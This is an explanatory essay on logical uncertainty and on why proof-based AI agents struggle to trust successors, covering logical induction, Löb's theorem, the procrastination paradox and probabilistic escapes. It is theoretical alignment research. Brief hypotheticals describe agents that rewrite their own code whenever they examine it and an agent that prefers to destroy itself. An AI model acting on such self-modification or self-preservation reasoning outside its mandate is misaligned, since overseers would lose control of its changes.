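# Self-trust and self-reference when beliefs about computations are learned

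## What does it mean to learn credences about computations?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but that one has not had time to compute. A mathematician who thinks the Riemann hypothesis is probably true is logically uncertain, and so is a programmer waiting on a long job who knows the code and the input but can't say what the output will be. The subject draws on logic, probability theory and machine learning theory. Its central question is what credences (degrees of belief, expressed as numbers between 0 and 1) a reasoner with limited computing time should hold about such facts.

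Some researchers hold that a reasoner can learn to predict the results of computations from results it has already seen, much as it learns to predict the weather, so credences about computations need no theory of their own. This view is called the learning-theoretic reduction, and a good deal supports it. The questions it leaves open are mostly about reasoners that think about themselves or about things they have built. One is whether an agent can trust a successor that it cannot outthink, where a successor is any later decision-maker the agent creates or becomes, including its own future self. The others are whether an agent can trust beliefs it has not formed yet and whether it can model a world that it is part of.

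### A late digit of π

*Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016), an introduction for mathematicians, starts with the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π. The digit has a definite value and is not random, but nobody has the computing power to find it. Most people would put the probability that it is a 7 at about 10%, which seems right even though mathematicians have not proved that the ten digits appear equally often in π.

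Being unsure what a computation will output is different from being unsure how an unseen coin landed. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a machine whose algorithm we know. We may be unsure of its output because its input was set by a coin toss we didn't see. Or we may be unsure because the machine computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, and we haven't worked that out. We can resolve the second uncertainty just by thinking, whereas we have to look at the coin to resolve the first.

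Standard probability theory does not allow the second doubt. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit is a 7. If φ is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, in the logician's sense that the first cannot hold without the second. The laws of probability require that Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) whenever A implies B, so a reasoner who obeys them must be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, the same argument applied to its negation requires a credence of 0 in φ. Either way, the reasoner cannot assign φ a credence of 10%. It must know every consequence of what it knows, a requirement philosophers call logical omniscience.

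Yuan reaches the same conclusion through a theorem that probably goes back to Haim Gaifman. Credences that obey the probability laws correspond exactly to probability distributions over models, the mathematical structures in which one's axioms hold. A provable statement holds in every model, so it gets probability 1. Such credences can be uncertain only about statements the axioms neither prove nor disprove. The axioms of arithmetic determine each digit of π, so they leave no room for uncertainty about it.

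The usual defence of the probability laws is that a reasoner who breaks them will accept a set of bets on which a bookie is certain to profit (a Dutch book). This defence makes the trouble worse, because a bookie who has computed more of π than the reasoner can also guarantee a profit. By this standard, anyone with unfinished arithmetic is irrational. The statistician I. J. Good saw the problem in 1950. The obvious fix is to enforce Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) only once somebody has proved that A implies B. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, this doesn't answer the original question of what probabilities the reasoner should assign before the proof exists.

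### The reduction, step by step

We can treat the digit as one question in a long stream of similar ones. The reasoner can compute the first million digits of π, run short programs to the end, or test small numbers for primality. Before seeing each result, it states a credence p. It then receives a penalty that grows with its error, such as the square of the difference between p and the truth value (1 if the claim is true, 0 if not).

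Suppose 7s make up a tenth of the digits and the reasoner has found no way to tell which digits are 7s. If it always answers p, its average penalty is 0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × p². This is smallest at p = 0.1, where it is 0.09. A reasoner that adjusts its method to lower the penalty will therefore end up answering 10%, unless it discovers a pattern that lets it lower the penalty further.

The last step takes the method that scored best on the questions with known answers and uses it on the rest. None of this involves a proof, and the reasoner treats a program's output as one more thing to observe and predict. But the last step is the one that needs defending, because the reasoner gets no score on the computations it cannot run. The three main versions of the reduction justify this step in different ways.

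### Prices that no fast trader can beat

The most developed version is logical induction, the work of five researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI agents. Each day the reasoner posts a price for every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents expresses a credence of 75%. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process publishes theorems. On day n, it might list every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

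The reasoner's opponents are programs called traders. On day n, a trader computes, in time polynomial in n, a strategy for buying and selling shares in response to the prices so far. Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings in every assignment of truth values that the published theorems do not yet rule out. The trader exploits the market if these valuations, over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no such trader exploits.

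A bad market shows how the definition works. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. Until the theorem appears, the trader risks only what it has spent. After that, every share it holds or buys is worth a dollar, so it gains 50 cents a day without end. The definition rules out prices like these. A trader can still win some money from a logical inductor, but not an unlimited amount at limited risk, so a logical inductor doesn't have to be omniscient. For example, the bookie who has computed one more digit of π can use it to win one bet, but this doesn't give him a way to keep winning forever.

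The same reasoning gives the 10% for an endless sequence of claims that a particular digit of π is a 7, where each digit is too late in the expansion to compute on the day in question within the inductor's running time. (The positions have to grow fast, because a trader can compute the nth digit in time polynomial in n.) If the prices stayed around 15 cents, a trader could sell a share in each claim, collect 15 cents, and pay out a dollar about one time in ten. It would make an average of 5 cents a share, and by keeping its open bets small it could cap its losses while its profits kept growing. If the prices stayed around 5 cents, a trader could profit by buying shares instead. So the prices have to approach 10 cents.

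All this assumes that the late digits look random to reasoners of that speed, which nobody has proved. If some quick formula predicted them, a trader could use it, and the prices would have to follow the formula instead. The result also concerns only the long run, so it doesn't guarantee a sensible price for any one digit.

More surprisingly, a logical inductor can become confident in claims before they are proved. Imagine a very slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. For each input n, running the program would prove the claim "the output on n is 0, 1 or 2". The inductor's day-n price for the nth claim approaches $1 as n grows, however long the run would take. Otherwise a trader could keep buying the underpriced claims and wait for them to pay.

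Computable logical inductors exist. Their construction combines all the efficient traders into one and then searches for prices at which that trader would not trade. A reader's comment under Yuan's article explains that such prices exist because the definition makes every trader's orders vary continuously with the prices, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem applies. The algorithm is far from practical, as Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge. It wastes computing time, has poor bounds on how long its guarantees take to hold, and has no method for choosing what to reason about.

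### A predictor and a challenger

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, approached the problem from practical machine learning in *Learning and logic*, an essay on Arbital, a site of explanatory articles about mathematics and AI. He worries that we may one day want a machine to pursue goals whose achievement no observation can confirm. The cleanest examples come from logic, such as finding, for some x, a y with f(x, y) = 1, where the function f is easy to write down but too slow to run.

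The plain form of the reduction would train a model on sentences short enough to check and trust it on the rest. Christiano doubts that a method as complicated as mathematical judgment will carry over to cases where nobody can tell whether it has carried over. His alternative gets a training signal from the hard sentences themselves. A predictor P assigns probabilities to sentences. A challenger A, trained at the same time, earns a reward whenever it catches P in an inconsistency. It has four kinds of challenge:

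- P's probability for φ should equal its probability for "φ and ψ" plus its probability for "φ and not ψ".
- Adding a special case to a general claim should not change the probability of the claim.
- Two sentences that are obviously equivalent should get the same probability.
- A fact that P has observed should get probability 1.

The arbiter checks whether P's answers are consistent, which it can do without knowing whether φ is true. If they aren't, it penalizes P according to how far they are from the nearest consistent set. With only the fourth kind of challenge, the game is ordinary supervised learning. The other kinds let A take P through a long computation one step at a time, so that P is penalized if its credence in the result doesn't fit its credences in the steps. They can also recover mathematical induction. Suppose P has high credence in φ(0) and in the claim that φ(n) always implies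 φ(n + 1), but low credence in φ(1,000,000). A can ask about the midpoint, pick the half in which P's credence drops, and repeat. After about twenty questions, A has two neighbouring numbers for which P's answers contradict each other.

A predictor that passed every possible challenge would have fully coherent credences, and so would be logically omniscient. Any real P will always have inconsistencies that A can find, so the only assurance is that P becomes consistent on the questions A happens to ask. Arbital's essay treats this as the scheme's worst defect. A should concentrate on sentences relevant to the one we care about, but the essay's ideas for measuring relevance, such as rewarding A more for challenges that are correlated with the target sentence according to P, have no principled justification. Logical induction has much the same problem, since it also penalizes incoherence without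 specifying which incoherences a reasoner with limited time should fix first.

### Programs as part of the environment

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on a learning theory of agents, uses functions instead of sentences. Her optimal polynomial-time estimators approximate a function that is too slow to compute, given a probability distribution over its inputs. An estimator is optimal if it runs in polynomial time and no other polynomial-time algorithm has a mean squared error that is lower by more than a negligible amount as the problems grow. If no fast algorithm beats a constant guess of one tenth on a randomly chosen late digit of π, then the constant guess is optimal, and its optimality fully explains why 10% is the right credence.

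Kosoy's later proposal, Turing reinforcement learning, adds actions. The learner learns by trial and reward, and it has a computer on which it can run any program for a limited time. Its prior (the credences it starts with) already reflects that the same program on the same input gives the same answer. Its hypotheses may be partial. For example, one might specify only that a certain physical process behaves like a certain program. Running a program is an action like any other, so the learner can find out from experience which computations are worth the time. In principle this addresses the gap in the other two versions, but Kosoy described the idea as half-baked and had not worked out the guarantees.

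### Does an advanced agent need logic?

In 2019 Kosoy debated this question with Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI. Demski argued for logic by analogy with prediction. An agent ultimately cares about reward, but judging its hypotheses by how well they predict observations helps, because predictions get much more feedback than rewards do and a hypothesis that predicts well tends to be useful for acting. He suggested that logic could help in a similarly indirect way. An agent could set itself puzzles, test its ways of reasoning on the ones it can check, and have done much of the practice before it meets a new situation. Someone who has just learned the rules of chess, for example, can improve by playing through games in their head, and is then limited by thinking time rather than by the number of matches available.

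Kosoy objects that this starts from a guess about what goes on inside an intelligent agent, when one should start from what the agent is supposed to achieve. Her own standard is usually a regret bound, a limit on how much less reward the agent gets than it would under the best policy available to it. Prediction is useful by that standard, because the algorithms for which she proves such bounds sample a model of the world and act on it. She knows of nothing comparable for logic. The agent will never run any program for more than a short time, and she expects that proving theorems about the programs it can't run would be either intractable or redundant.

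Demski replied that by feedback he meant practice on computations the agent can finish, which then helps with those it can't, rather than theorem-proving. Kosoy accepted that much and showed how her own framework would handle it. Suppose part of the environment behaves like a program that is short but slow. The agent needs few observations to learn this because the program is short, but the program's answers come too late to be much use. Suppose a second program computes the same function quickly but is very long. Learning directly from observation that the environment behaves like the long program would take an enormous amount of data. But the agent can run both programs in its idle time and learn that they agree, which is a purely mathematical fact. Combined with the few observations, this gives it a fast and accurate model.

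Kosoy seems to be right on the narrow question, because the useful part of Demski's suggestion can be restated in a framework without proofs. Demski still has a fair point that people do estimate the odds of arithmetical conjectures, and that logical induction, though unusable, describes what it means to do this well. Kosoy grants that logical induction influenced her too, by moving her away from reasoners that need a complete model of the world, but she doesn't think the logic was the part that mattered.

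Demski and Kosoy also discussed agents that can read each other's source code. Demski holds that this makes a single game resemble a repeated one. Kosoy found a version that again needs no proofs. Two programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each program must always have an answer ready and may simulate the other. At each step there is a small chance that time runs out and its current answer becomes final. A program that starts with "cooperate" and then copies the other's current answer is playing tit-for-tat within a one-shot game. If both programs do this and the chance of stopping is small enough, neither gains by switching strategies.

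Kosoy left open one class of problems, cooperation between reasoners who choose alike because they reason alike. She thought work on it should begin with the grain of truth problem, which is that a learner's prior must give positive probability to what is actually happening, including the behaviour of other learners like itself.

### When the computation is the reasoner

For computations that have nothing to do with the reasoner, the reduction explains why a 10% credence in an already settled digit can be reasonable, because no method the reasoner has the resources to run does better. It also explains how thinking alone can change a credence, and how a reasoner can reasonably be confident in a claim before proving it. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas. After enough of them have turned out correct,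 Hardy is right to expect the next one to hold, even if he is far from being able to prove it.

To learn credences about computations, a reasoner needs many similar questions with answers, and those answers must not depend on its predictions. For example, Ramanujan's formulas were true or false regardless of what Hardy thought of them.

A simple program can break the second condition. It runs the reasoner's own forecasting method on the question "will this program output 1?", then outputs 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. If the forecast p is below one half, the program outputs 1 and the squared error is (1 − p)², which is more than a quarter. If p is one half or higher, the program outputs 0 and the squared error is p², which is at least a quarter. More feedback doesn't help, because the program also uses any improvement in the forecasting method.

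The market version is a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Traders should buy it below 50 cents, when it is worth a dollar, and sell it at 50 cents or above, when it is worth nothing. Garrabrant and colleagues require continuous trading strategies partly for this reason. Traders then see prices only to a finite precision and can't all switch from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents, so a stable price can exist. The inductor still comes to have accurate beliefs about its own prices.

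The program needs only enough computing power to run the forecaster and some reason to respond to the forecast. An agent's future self has both, so the program is more than a trick. The future self remembers what the agent predicted, usually has more time to think, and may act differently because of the prediction.

An agent that tries to learn about the whole world faces a related difficulty, because the world includes the agent. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts this with the traditional picture, in which an agent stands outside its environment and can model it in every detail. An embedded agent's models have to fit inside the world they describe. Learning guarantees commonly assume that the truth, or at least some true partial description, is among the learner's hypotheses. If a learner can consider only hypotheses that take less computation to run than the learner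 itself, then two equally powerful learners in the same world cannot include each other among their hypotheses.

The first condition, a supply of similar questions with answers, is harder to meet when the questions are about successors. An agent has most reason to build or become a successor when the successor will make better decisions than the agent can make now, so the agent can't work out those decisions beforehand to check them. It can watch the successor handle small cases, but it may have to decide whether to hand over control only once, and it gets feedback on that decision only after the successor is in charge. An agent that acts only on what it can prove gets no help even from the small cases. It has to prove in advance, from the successor's design, that whatever the successor does will be acceptable.

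## Why can a proof-based agent not fully trust its successor?

People often make judgments of this kind without proofs. When IBM's programmers ran Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, they didn't know which moves it would play. But they knew how it searched through possible continuations, so they could tell that it would try to win and would be good at it. The explainer *Vingean reflection* uses Deep Blue to illustrate reasoning about a successor from general facts about how it decides, when one cannot predict its particular actions. The term is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about the difficulty of depicting minds smarter than one's own.

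An agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. Researchers at MIRI call this the Vingean principle, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) argues that formal models of self-improvement should respect it. The usual model of a rational agent, which picks the action with the highest expected utility, violates it. To compare two actions, such an agent has to know what will happen after each one. What happens depends on its own later choices, so it has to plan those for every contingency before making its first choice.

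Proofs are more promising, because one proof can cover all of a successor's actions without listing them. MIRI's researchers don't expect real agents to act on formal proofs alone, but they use proofs as a model of abstract reasoning. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) looked for agents that would approve building very similar agents, which would in turn approve building others, like tiles repeated across a floor. In general, a property tiles if an agent that has it does not prefer to remove it from its successors. The most straightforward design for such an agent fails because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

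### Löb's theorem

Let T be a theory, such as Peano arithmetic, that can express statements about its own proofs. A proof is a string of symbols, and we can code any string as a number, so "this number codes a proof of that sentence" is a statement of arithmetic. We write □P for "T proves P".

Anyone who relies on T presumably thinks that whatever it proves is true. We might therefore hope that T proves □P → P ("if P is provable, then P") for every sentence P. Logicians call this list of statements the soundness schema of T. Löb found that T proves very little of it:

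> If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

In other words, T can prove "if P is provable, then P" only when it can prove P anyway. The argument uses three facts about provability:

- If T proves A, then T also proves □A, because checking a given proof is a finite calculation.
- T proves that proofs can be chained together. If A → B and A are both provable, so is B.
- T proves □A → □□A, which is the first fact stated inside T.

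The proof also uses a self-referential sentence, Ψ, which means "if this sentence is provable, then P". Kurt Gödel showed how to construct such sentences. T proves that Ψ is equivalent to □Ψ → P.

Now assume that T proves □P → P. The rest of the argument goes as follows:

1. If Ψ is provable, then so is its equivalent, □Ψ → P.
2. If Ψ is provable, then so is □Ψ, by the third fact.
3. Chaining these together, if Ψ is provable, then P is provable. All of this reasoning can take place in T, so T proves □Ψ → □P.
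4. We assumed that T proves □P → P, so T proves □Ψ → P.
5. But □Ψ → P is equivalent to Ψ, so T proves Ψ.
6. By the first fact, T proves □Ψ. Together with step 4, this means that T proves P.

Suppose P is the false statement 0 = 1. Then □P → P amounts to the claim that T does not prove 0 = 1, which means that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proves this claim, it also proves 0 = 1. So a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

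### Handing over a reservoir

Suppose an agent controls the gates of a reservoir and aims to keep it from ever overflowing. The agent takes an action only after proving in T that the action achieves this goal. Because the agent is slow and storms come quickly, it considers handing control to a successor that is a thousand times faster but has the same goal, theory and rule. Building the successor is itself an action, so the agent must first prove in T that the reservoir will never overflow with the successor in control.

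The agent can get part of the way by reading the successor's code. Call a gate setting s safe if using it prevents an overflow. The code guarantees that the successor will choose s only if it has found a proof in T that s is safe. The agent can therefore prove:

(the successor chooses s) → □(s is safe)

But it needs to prove:

(the successor chooses s) → (s is safe)

To infer that a setting s is safe from the successor's proof that it is, the agent needs T to prove □(s is safe) → (s is safe) for every setting the successor might choose. By Löb's theorem, a consistent T proves this only for the settings it already proves safe.

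The agent can easily prove that the setting "shut every gate during a storm" is unsafe. To be sure that the successor won't choose it, the agent also has to prove that T contains no proof that the setting is safe. But an inconsistent theory proves everything, including that the setting is safe, so the agent would have to prove that T is consistent, which it can't do. As far as the agent can prove, the successor might find a proof that shutting the gates is safe and then flood the valley. We can dismiss this possibility because we believe that arithmetic is consistent, but the agent can't do the same because it acts only on proofs in T.

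Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this problem the Löbian obstacle. The agent would have the same trouble approving an exact copy of itself, or the decisions it will make tomorrow, so the problem doesn't depend on the successor's speed.

This obstacle applies to practically any successor that makes its own decisions by the same standard. A cautious agent that avoided every design without a safety proof would therefore rule out far more than a few safe designs.

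The agent could try to check the successor's actions in advance. For each possible storm, it could simulate the successor's search, see which setting comes out, and prove that this setting is safe. The agent would not need to trust the successor in general, but it would have to do all of the successor's work at its own slower speed before the storm arrives, and if it could do that, it would not need the successor.

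The agent would do better to keep the successor as an adviser and check each of its proofs before moving a gate. Checking a proof is usually much faster than finding one, but the gates would still have to wait for the slow agent, and the agent could never step aside or replace its own code.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) includes among its precursors Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 Gödel machine, a self-improving system based on proofs. It rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Such a system is limited in what it can prove about a version of itself that will go on making decisions.

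### A chain of weaker theories

The obvious fix is to give the successor a weaker theory than its parent's. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ plus every statement of the form "if T₀ proves P, then P". T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T₁ can prove that everything T₀ proves is true, so it can approve a successor that acts on proofs in T₀. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because T₁ proves the soundness of T₀ and not its own soundness.

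The drawback is that the chain of successors is finite. An agent that starts with T₃ can have a successor with T₂, which can have one with T₁, which can have one with T₀, and that last agent can't approve another. Starting with T₁₀₀ allows a hundred generations of successors. If the agent revises itself once a day, it has to stop after a little over three months, even if every revision was an improvement. Some researchers compare this to telomeres, the ends of chromosomes, which get shorter each time a cell divides.

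Starting with a stronger theory doesn't solve the problem. An agent whose theory combines all the Tₙ can trust a successor that uses any one of them. The agent doesn't have to choose n until it builds the successor, but after that only n generations are left. We can extend the chain with further infinite levels, but every descent still ends after finitely many steps.

Engineers have built something similar. A reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *consolidated public reviews* describes software for reasoning about programs that check proofs about programs that check proofs, and so on. The number of levels it can handle depends on how large an inaccessible cardinal (a kind of infinite number) the user is willing to assume exists.

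The chain also works against the purpose of building successors, which is to get better reasoners, because each one has a weaker theory than its parent. Giving the successor a stronger theory wouldn't help, because the agent would then need to trust everything in its own theory plus whatever the stronger theory adds.

If we know how many generations we need, a long enough chain fully solves the problem. Some recent work also settles for limited trust. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) drops exact self-verification and requires only that a system approximately trust its successor over a fixed period. *The Self-Improvement Problem*, which is about verifying proposed changes to an agent, similarly responds to the limits it proves by considering finitely many proposals and evaluating each for a bounded time.

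### Trust that never runs out

Herreshoff found a way to continue the chain forever, now known as Marcello's waterfall. It uses an infinite sequence of theories W₀, W₁, W₂, … In one version, Wₙ is Peano arithmetic plus the claim that, unless the number n codes a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory, everything Wₙ₊₁ proves is true. An agent that uses Wₙ can check whether n codes such a proof. If set theory is consistent, no number does, so the agent can approve a successor that uses Wₙ₊₁. That successor can approve one that uses Wₙ₊₂, and so on.

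Surprisingly, these theories don't contradict themselves if set theory is consistent. Suppose set theory did have a contradiction, coded by the number k. Then Wₖ would include no claim about Wₖ₊₁, so it would be ordinary arithmetic, and its theorems would be true. The theorems of the theory before it would then also be true, and so on back to W₀. So if W₀ were inconsistent, set theory could prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out if set theory is consistent.

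However, a theory can be consistent and still prove false things, and an agent that uses these theories will make bad decisions. Imagine that an agent's goal is for somebody to press a button at some point. It doesn't matter when. Each day the agent can press the button or leave the decision to tomorrow's version of itself. Before pressing, it considers waiting:

1. Tomorrow's version will act only if it has proved that its action leads to someone pressing the button.
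2. It can always find such an action, because it can press the button itself.
3. Whatever tomorrow's version proves is true.
4. So if I wait today, someone will press the button eventually.

The agent has now proved that waiting achieves its goal, so it waits. The next day, its successor reasons the same way and also waits. Each successor after that does the same, so nobody ever presses the button, even though every version has a proof that someone will. This is the procrastination paradox.

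A deadline would prevent this, because the last version before the deadline could not pass the task on. So would any preference for pressing earlier, if the agent had to take into account what it loses by delaying. Some researchers therefore suspect that the paradox comes from an artificial kind of goal. But not everyone wants to give up goals that extend indefinitely. If we give less and less weight to times further in the future, then a wonderful civilization that lasts long enough and then dies is almost as good as one that never ends. People disagree about whether to accept this.

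### Two ways to avoid procrastination

*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a summary of discussions at a MIRI workshop, reports that two designs avoid both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. One is the consistency waterfall, the same endless chain with a weaker kind of trust. Each theory proves that the next one is consistent, but not that everything the next one proves is true.

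Knowing that the successor's theory is consistent is enough for an agent to believe a proof in that theory that the reservoir never overflows. In these models, the world is a computation. If the reservoir overflowed on day 900, we could confirm this by running the computation for 900 days, so the theory could prove it. If the theory also proved that the reservoir never overflows, it would be inconsistent.

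The same argument doesn't work for the button. However many days pass without a press, someone could still press it later, so no finite record contradicts the claim that someone will. A consistent theory could therefore prove this claim even if it is false. The agent has no proof that waiting will work, so it presses the button. The drawback is that it can trust its successor only about goals for which any failure would happen at a definite moment, such as preventing an overflow.

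The other design is parametric polymorphism, developed by MIRI researcher Benja Fallenstein. All the agents use the same theory, which has an extra symbol, κ (kappa), for an unspecified natural number. The theory also has a restricted rule of self-trust: if κ is greater than 0 and the theory proves a statement about κ, then that statement is true of κ − 1.

Suppose the agent's goal is to prevent an overflow today and for the next κ days. Tomorrow's version will act only after proving that there will be no overflow tomorrow or in the κ days after that. Today's agent can't accept this conclusion as it stands, but it can accept the same statement with κ − 1 in place of κ. The weaker statement covers the days up to κ days from today, which is as far as the agent's own goal extends. If κ is 0, the goal covers only today, so the agent doesn't need to trust its successor. In both cases, it can approve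 its successor.

The successor can have the same code and the same theory. The agents can't run out of generations, because κ has no fixed value. The theory is sound for every value of κ. If κ is 0, the rule of self-trust is vacuously true, so everything the theory proves is true. The rule is therefore also correct when κ is 1, then when κ is 2, and so on.

This design handles the button too. The goal becomes for someone to press the button today or within the next κ days. The theory can't rule out that κ is 0, in which case someone has to press it today. So the agent can't prove that waiting works, and it presses the button.

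The disadvantage is that the agent trusts a copy of itself only about later stages of its goal. It can accept that tomorrow's version will do well from tomorrow onwards, but it can't accept a copy's proof about what to do now. According to *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, Yudkowsky objected that such an agent trusts future versions of itself only because they are in the future.

### Notes and copies

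The workshop participants came up with further tests of whether an agent trusts reasoning like its own. In one, an agent running out of memory proves a difficult theorem and writes the result in a notebook, without the proof. When it needs the theorem again a week later, it knows that it writes down only what it has proved, so it can conclude that the theorem is provable. But by Löb's theorem, it has no general way to infer the theorem from its provability, so it may have to prove it again.

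The mathematician Nik Weaver suggested a way around this. An agent that has proved □P, □□P, or any longer version could act as if it had proved P. This rule can only govern the agent's actions, because using it inside the agent's theory would cause an inconsistency. The proposal solves the problem with the notebook but doesn't remove the original obstacle.

In another test, an agent facing a hard decision sees an exact copy of itself, in the same situation, choose an action. The agent can prove that the copy takes only actions the copy has proved safe. Taking the same action would save the agent a lot of time, but under most of these designs it can't justify that choice. Weaver's proposal doesn't help either, because the agent can't learn from watching the copy how many boxes to put in front of "this action is safe".

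One reader replied that an agent shouldn't imitate its copy in this way. Suppose a reliable predictor told the agent that it was about to take a certain action. The agent could reason that it takes only safe actions, so this one must be safe, and then take it. The same reasoning would lead it to take any action the predictor named, without anyone having checked whether the action was safe. The problem now specifies that the copy made the decision by itself, or at least that the chain of copying started with one that did. That seems to answer the objection, because some agent has then checked that the action is safe.

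The last test is whether an agent will choose to keep running unchanged. An agent with a strict safety requirement may be unable to prove that its future behavior will be safe, so it may prefer to destroy itself. The waterfall agents avoid this by replacing themselves with slightly modified versions, but as a result they want to rewrite themselves whenever they examine their own code. An agent based on parametric polymorphism can leave itself as it is.

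### When Löb's theorem helps

In one simple model, agents do trust successors that use exactly the same theory. Each agent in a long line can continue, quit or explode. Continuing is best if no later agent explodes; otherwise, quitting is better. Every agent goes through a fixed list of checks, such as whether it can prove that continuing gives it at least a certain payoff, and takes the first action whose check passes.

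Suppose an agent's successor starts by checking whether it can prove that it should explode. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so if arithmetic were inconsistent, the check would succeed and the successor would explode. The agent can't prove that arithmetic is consistent, so it can't prove that continuing is safe. The agent therefore quits, even though the successor would not have exploded.

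Now suppose every agent first checks whether continuing gives the best payoff, and that this is provable from their design. If there were a proof that all the agents continue, each agent's first check would succeed, so all of them would continue. We can carry out this reasoning inside arithmetic, so arithmetic proves that if "all the agents continue" is provable, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves that all the agents continue, and so they do.

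Here the theorem that usually prevents self-trust makes it possible, but only if the agent checks its options in the right order. If the agent has to consider exploding before it considers continuing, the proof fails, even though the agent is no more likely to explode. The result therefore seems too fragile a basis for trusting successors in general.

### Can an agent just believe in its own logic?

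The essay *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that the problem comes from asking for the wrong kind of assurance, because no agent can prove that its reasoning will work in the world. A chess program that doesn't know about castling, for example, can follow its rules perfectly and still be wrong about the game. David Hume made a similar point about induction, and people manage without such a proof. The essay proposes that every agent must believe its logic L is sound, but that this belief is about how L relates to the world and isn't one of L's axioms. Such an agent would accept any valid proof in L, whoever found it, so it could leave proving things to a faster successor. It could also hold the belief with less than certainty and revise it when its reasoning led to mistakes.

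Demski objected that this only moves the problem. Adding to L the belief that L is sound gives a stronger system, L′. An agent that uses L′ can trust agents that use L but not agents that use L′, so it still can't trust itself. If the added belief is instead that L and this very belief are sound together, the agent is inconsistent by Gödel's theorem.

The essay's author answered that the successor doesn't need the extra belief, because the agent can rely on the successor's proofs as long as they are valid in L. Demski replied that the successor is then a weaker reasoner than its parent, as in the chain of descending theories. If the agent is also limited to acting on proofs in L, it can't use its belief to approve the successor. Demski asked several times for a design that would decide to delegate, and didn't get one.

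Demski later admitted that he had been too stubborn about what counts as trust, and pointed out that the 2013 paper says only that Löb's theorem seems at first to be an obstacle. But his objection still looks right for agents that act only on proofs. The belief can affect what such an agent does only if it is part of the reasoning that decides the agent's actions, and Löb's theorem applies to that reasoning too.

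The essay's suggestion to hold the belief with less than certainty is more convincing. An agent that does this acts without waiting for proofs, so the derivation of the obstacle doesn't apply to it directly. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) points out that Stuart Armstrong had already noticed in 2013 that agents who reason with probabilities escape the obstacle, but that he didn't show they would approve successors like themselves.

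## Does the obstacle remain when proof is replaced by probability?

Armstrong's escape depends on a single step of Löb's argument. To find it, suppose the agent still has a theory T but also has credences, which T can describe. Now read □P as "my credence in P is at least 90%" instead of "T proves P". The three facts that Löb's argument used become three claims about the agent:

- If T proves A, then T also proves that the agent's credence in A is at least 90%.
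- If the agent's credence is at least 90% in both A and "if A then B", then it is at least 90% in B.
- If the agent's credence in A is at least 90%, then it is at least 90% confident that this is so.

The claim that chaining preserves high credence is false. For example, there could be ten equally likely cases: one where A and B are both false, one where only A is true, and eight where both are true. A holds in nine cases. So does "if A then B", which logicians count as true whenever A is false. But B holds in only eight, so 90% credence in each premise guarantees only 80% credence in B. Chaining does preserve truth, which is all that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* requires of a valid argument.

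If the agent has credence p in each of n premises, its credence in a conclusion that follows from them is at least 1 − n(1 − p). With a hundred premises, this lower bound is 0 when p is 99% and 99% when p is 99.99%. For an argument of fixed length, the bound approaches 1 as p does, and at p = 1 the agent can chain steps as it would in a proof.

Löb's argument is short, so it can absorb a small loss. Armstrong allowed for this by using several thresholds. Suppose T proves that if the agent's credence in Q is at least 80%, then Q is true. Let L be a sentence that means "if the agent's credence in L is at least 90%, then Q". The argument starts as before:

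1. Suppose the agent's credence in L is at least 91%.
2. Then the agent is almost certain that its credence in L is at least 90%.
3. By the meaning of L, the agent's credence in Q must be at least 90%, allowing for a small loss.
4. This is more than 80%, so Q is true.

So T proves that Q is true if the agent's credence in L is at least 91%. Löb's argument would need the same result for 90%, because that is the number in L. The gap comes from step 2. An agent with a credence of exactly 90% can't be sure that the true figure isn't slightly lower, so its knowledge of its own credences needs a margin. The margin can be as small as we like, but if it were zero, the argument would succeed. Löb's proof therefore fails for a probabilistic reasoner at the step about introspection, and not because chaining inferences loses probability.

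Armstrong also found a counterexample to the version of Löb's theorem for credences. T proves that 0 = 1 is false. Suppose T also proves that the agent's credence in any given theorem is as close to 1 as we like, and that its credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1. Then T proves that the agent's credence in 0 = 1 is below 90%. So T also proves "if the agent's credence in 0 = 1 is at least 90%, then 0 = 1", because it proves that the "if" part is false. If Löb's theorem held for credences, T would then prove 0 = 1.

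The counterexample works for every threshold above zero. It leaves open only a version about claims that would have to be true if the agent gave them any positive credence. The original theorem still applies to what T proves. But unlike a proof-based agent, this agent can know that it will never be confident of 0 = 1.

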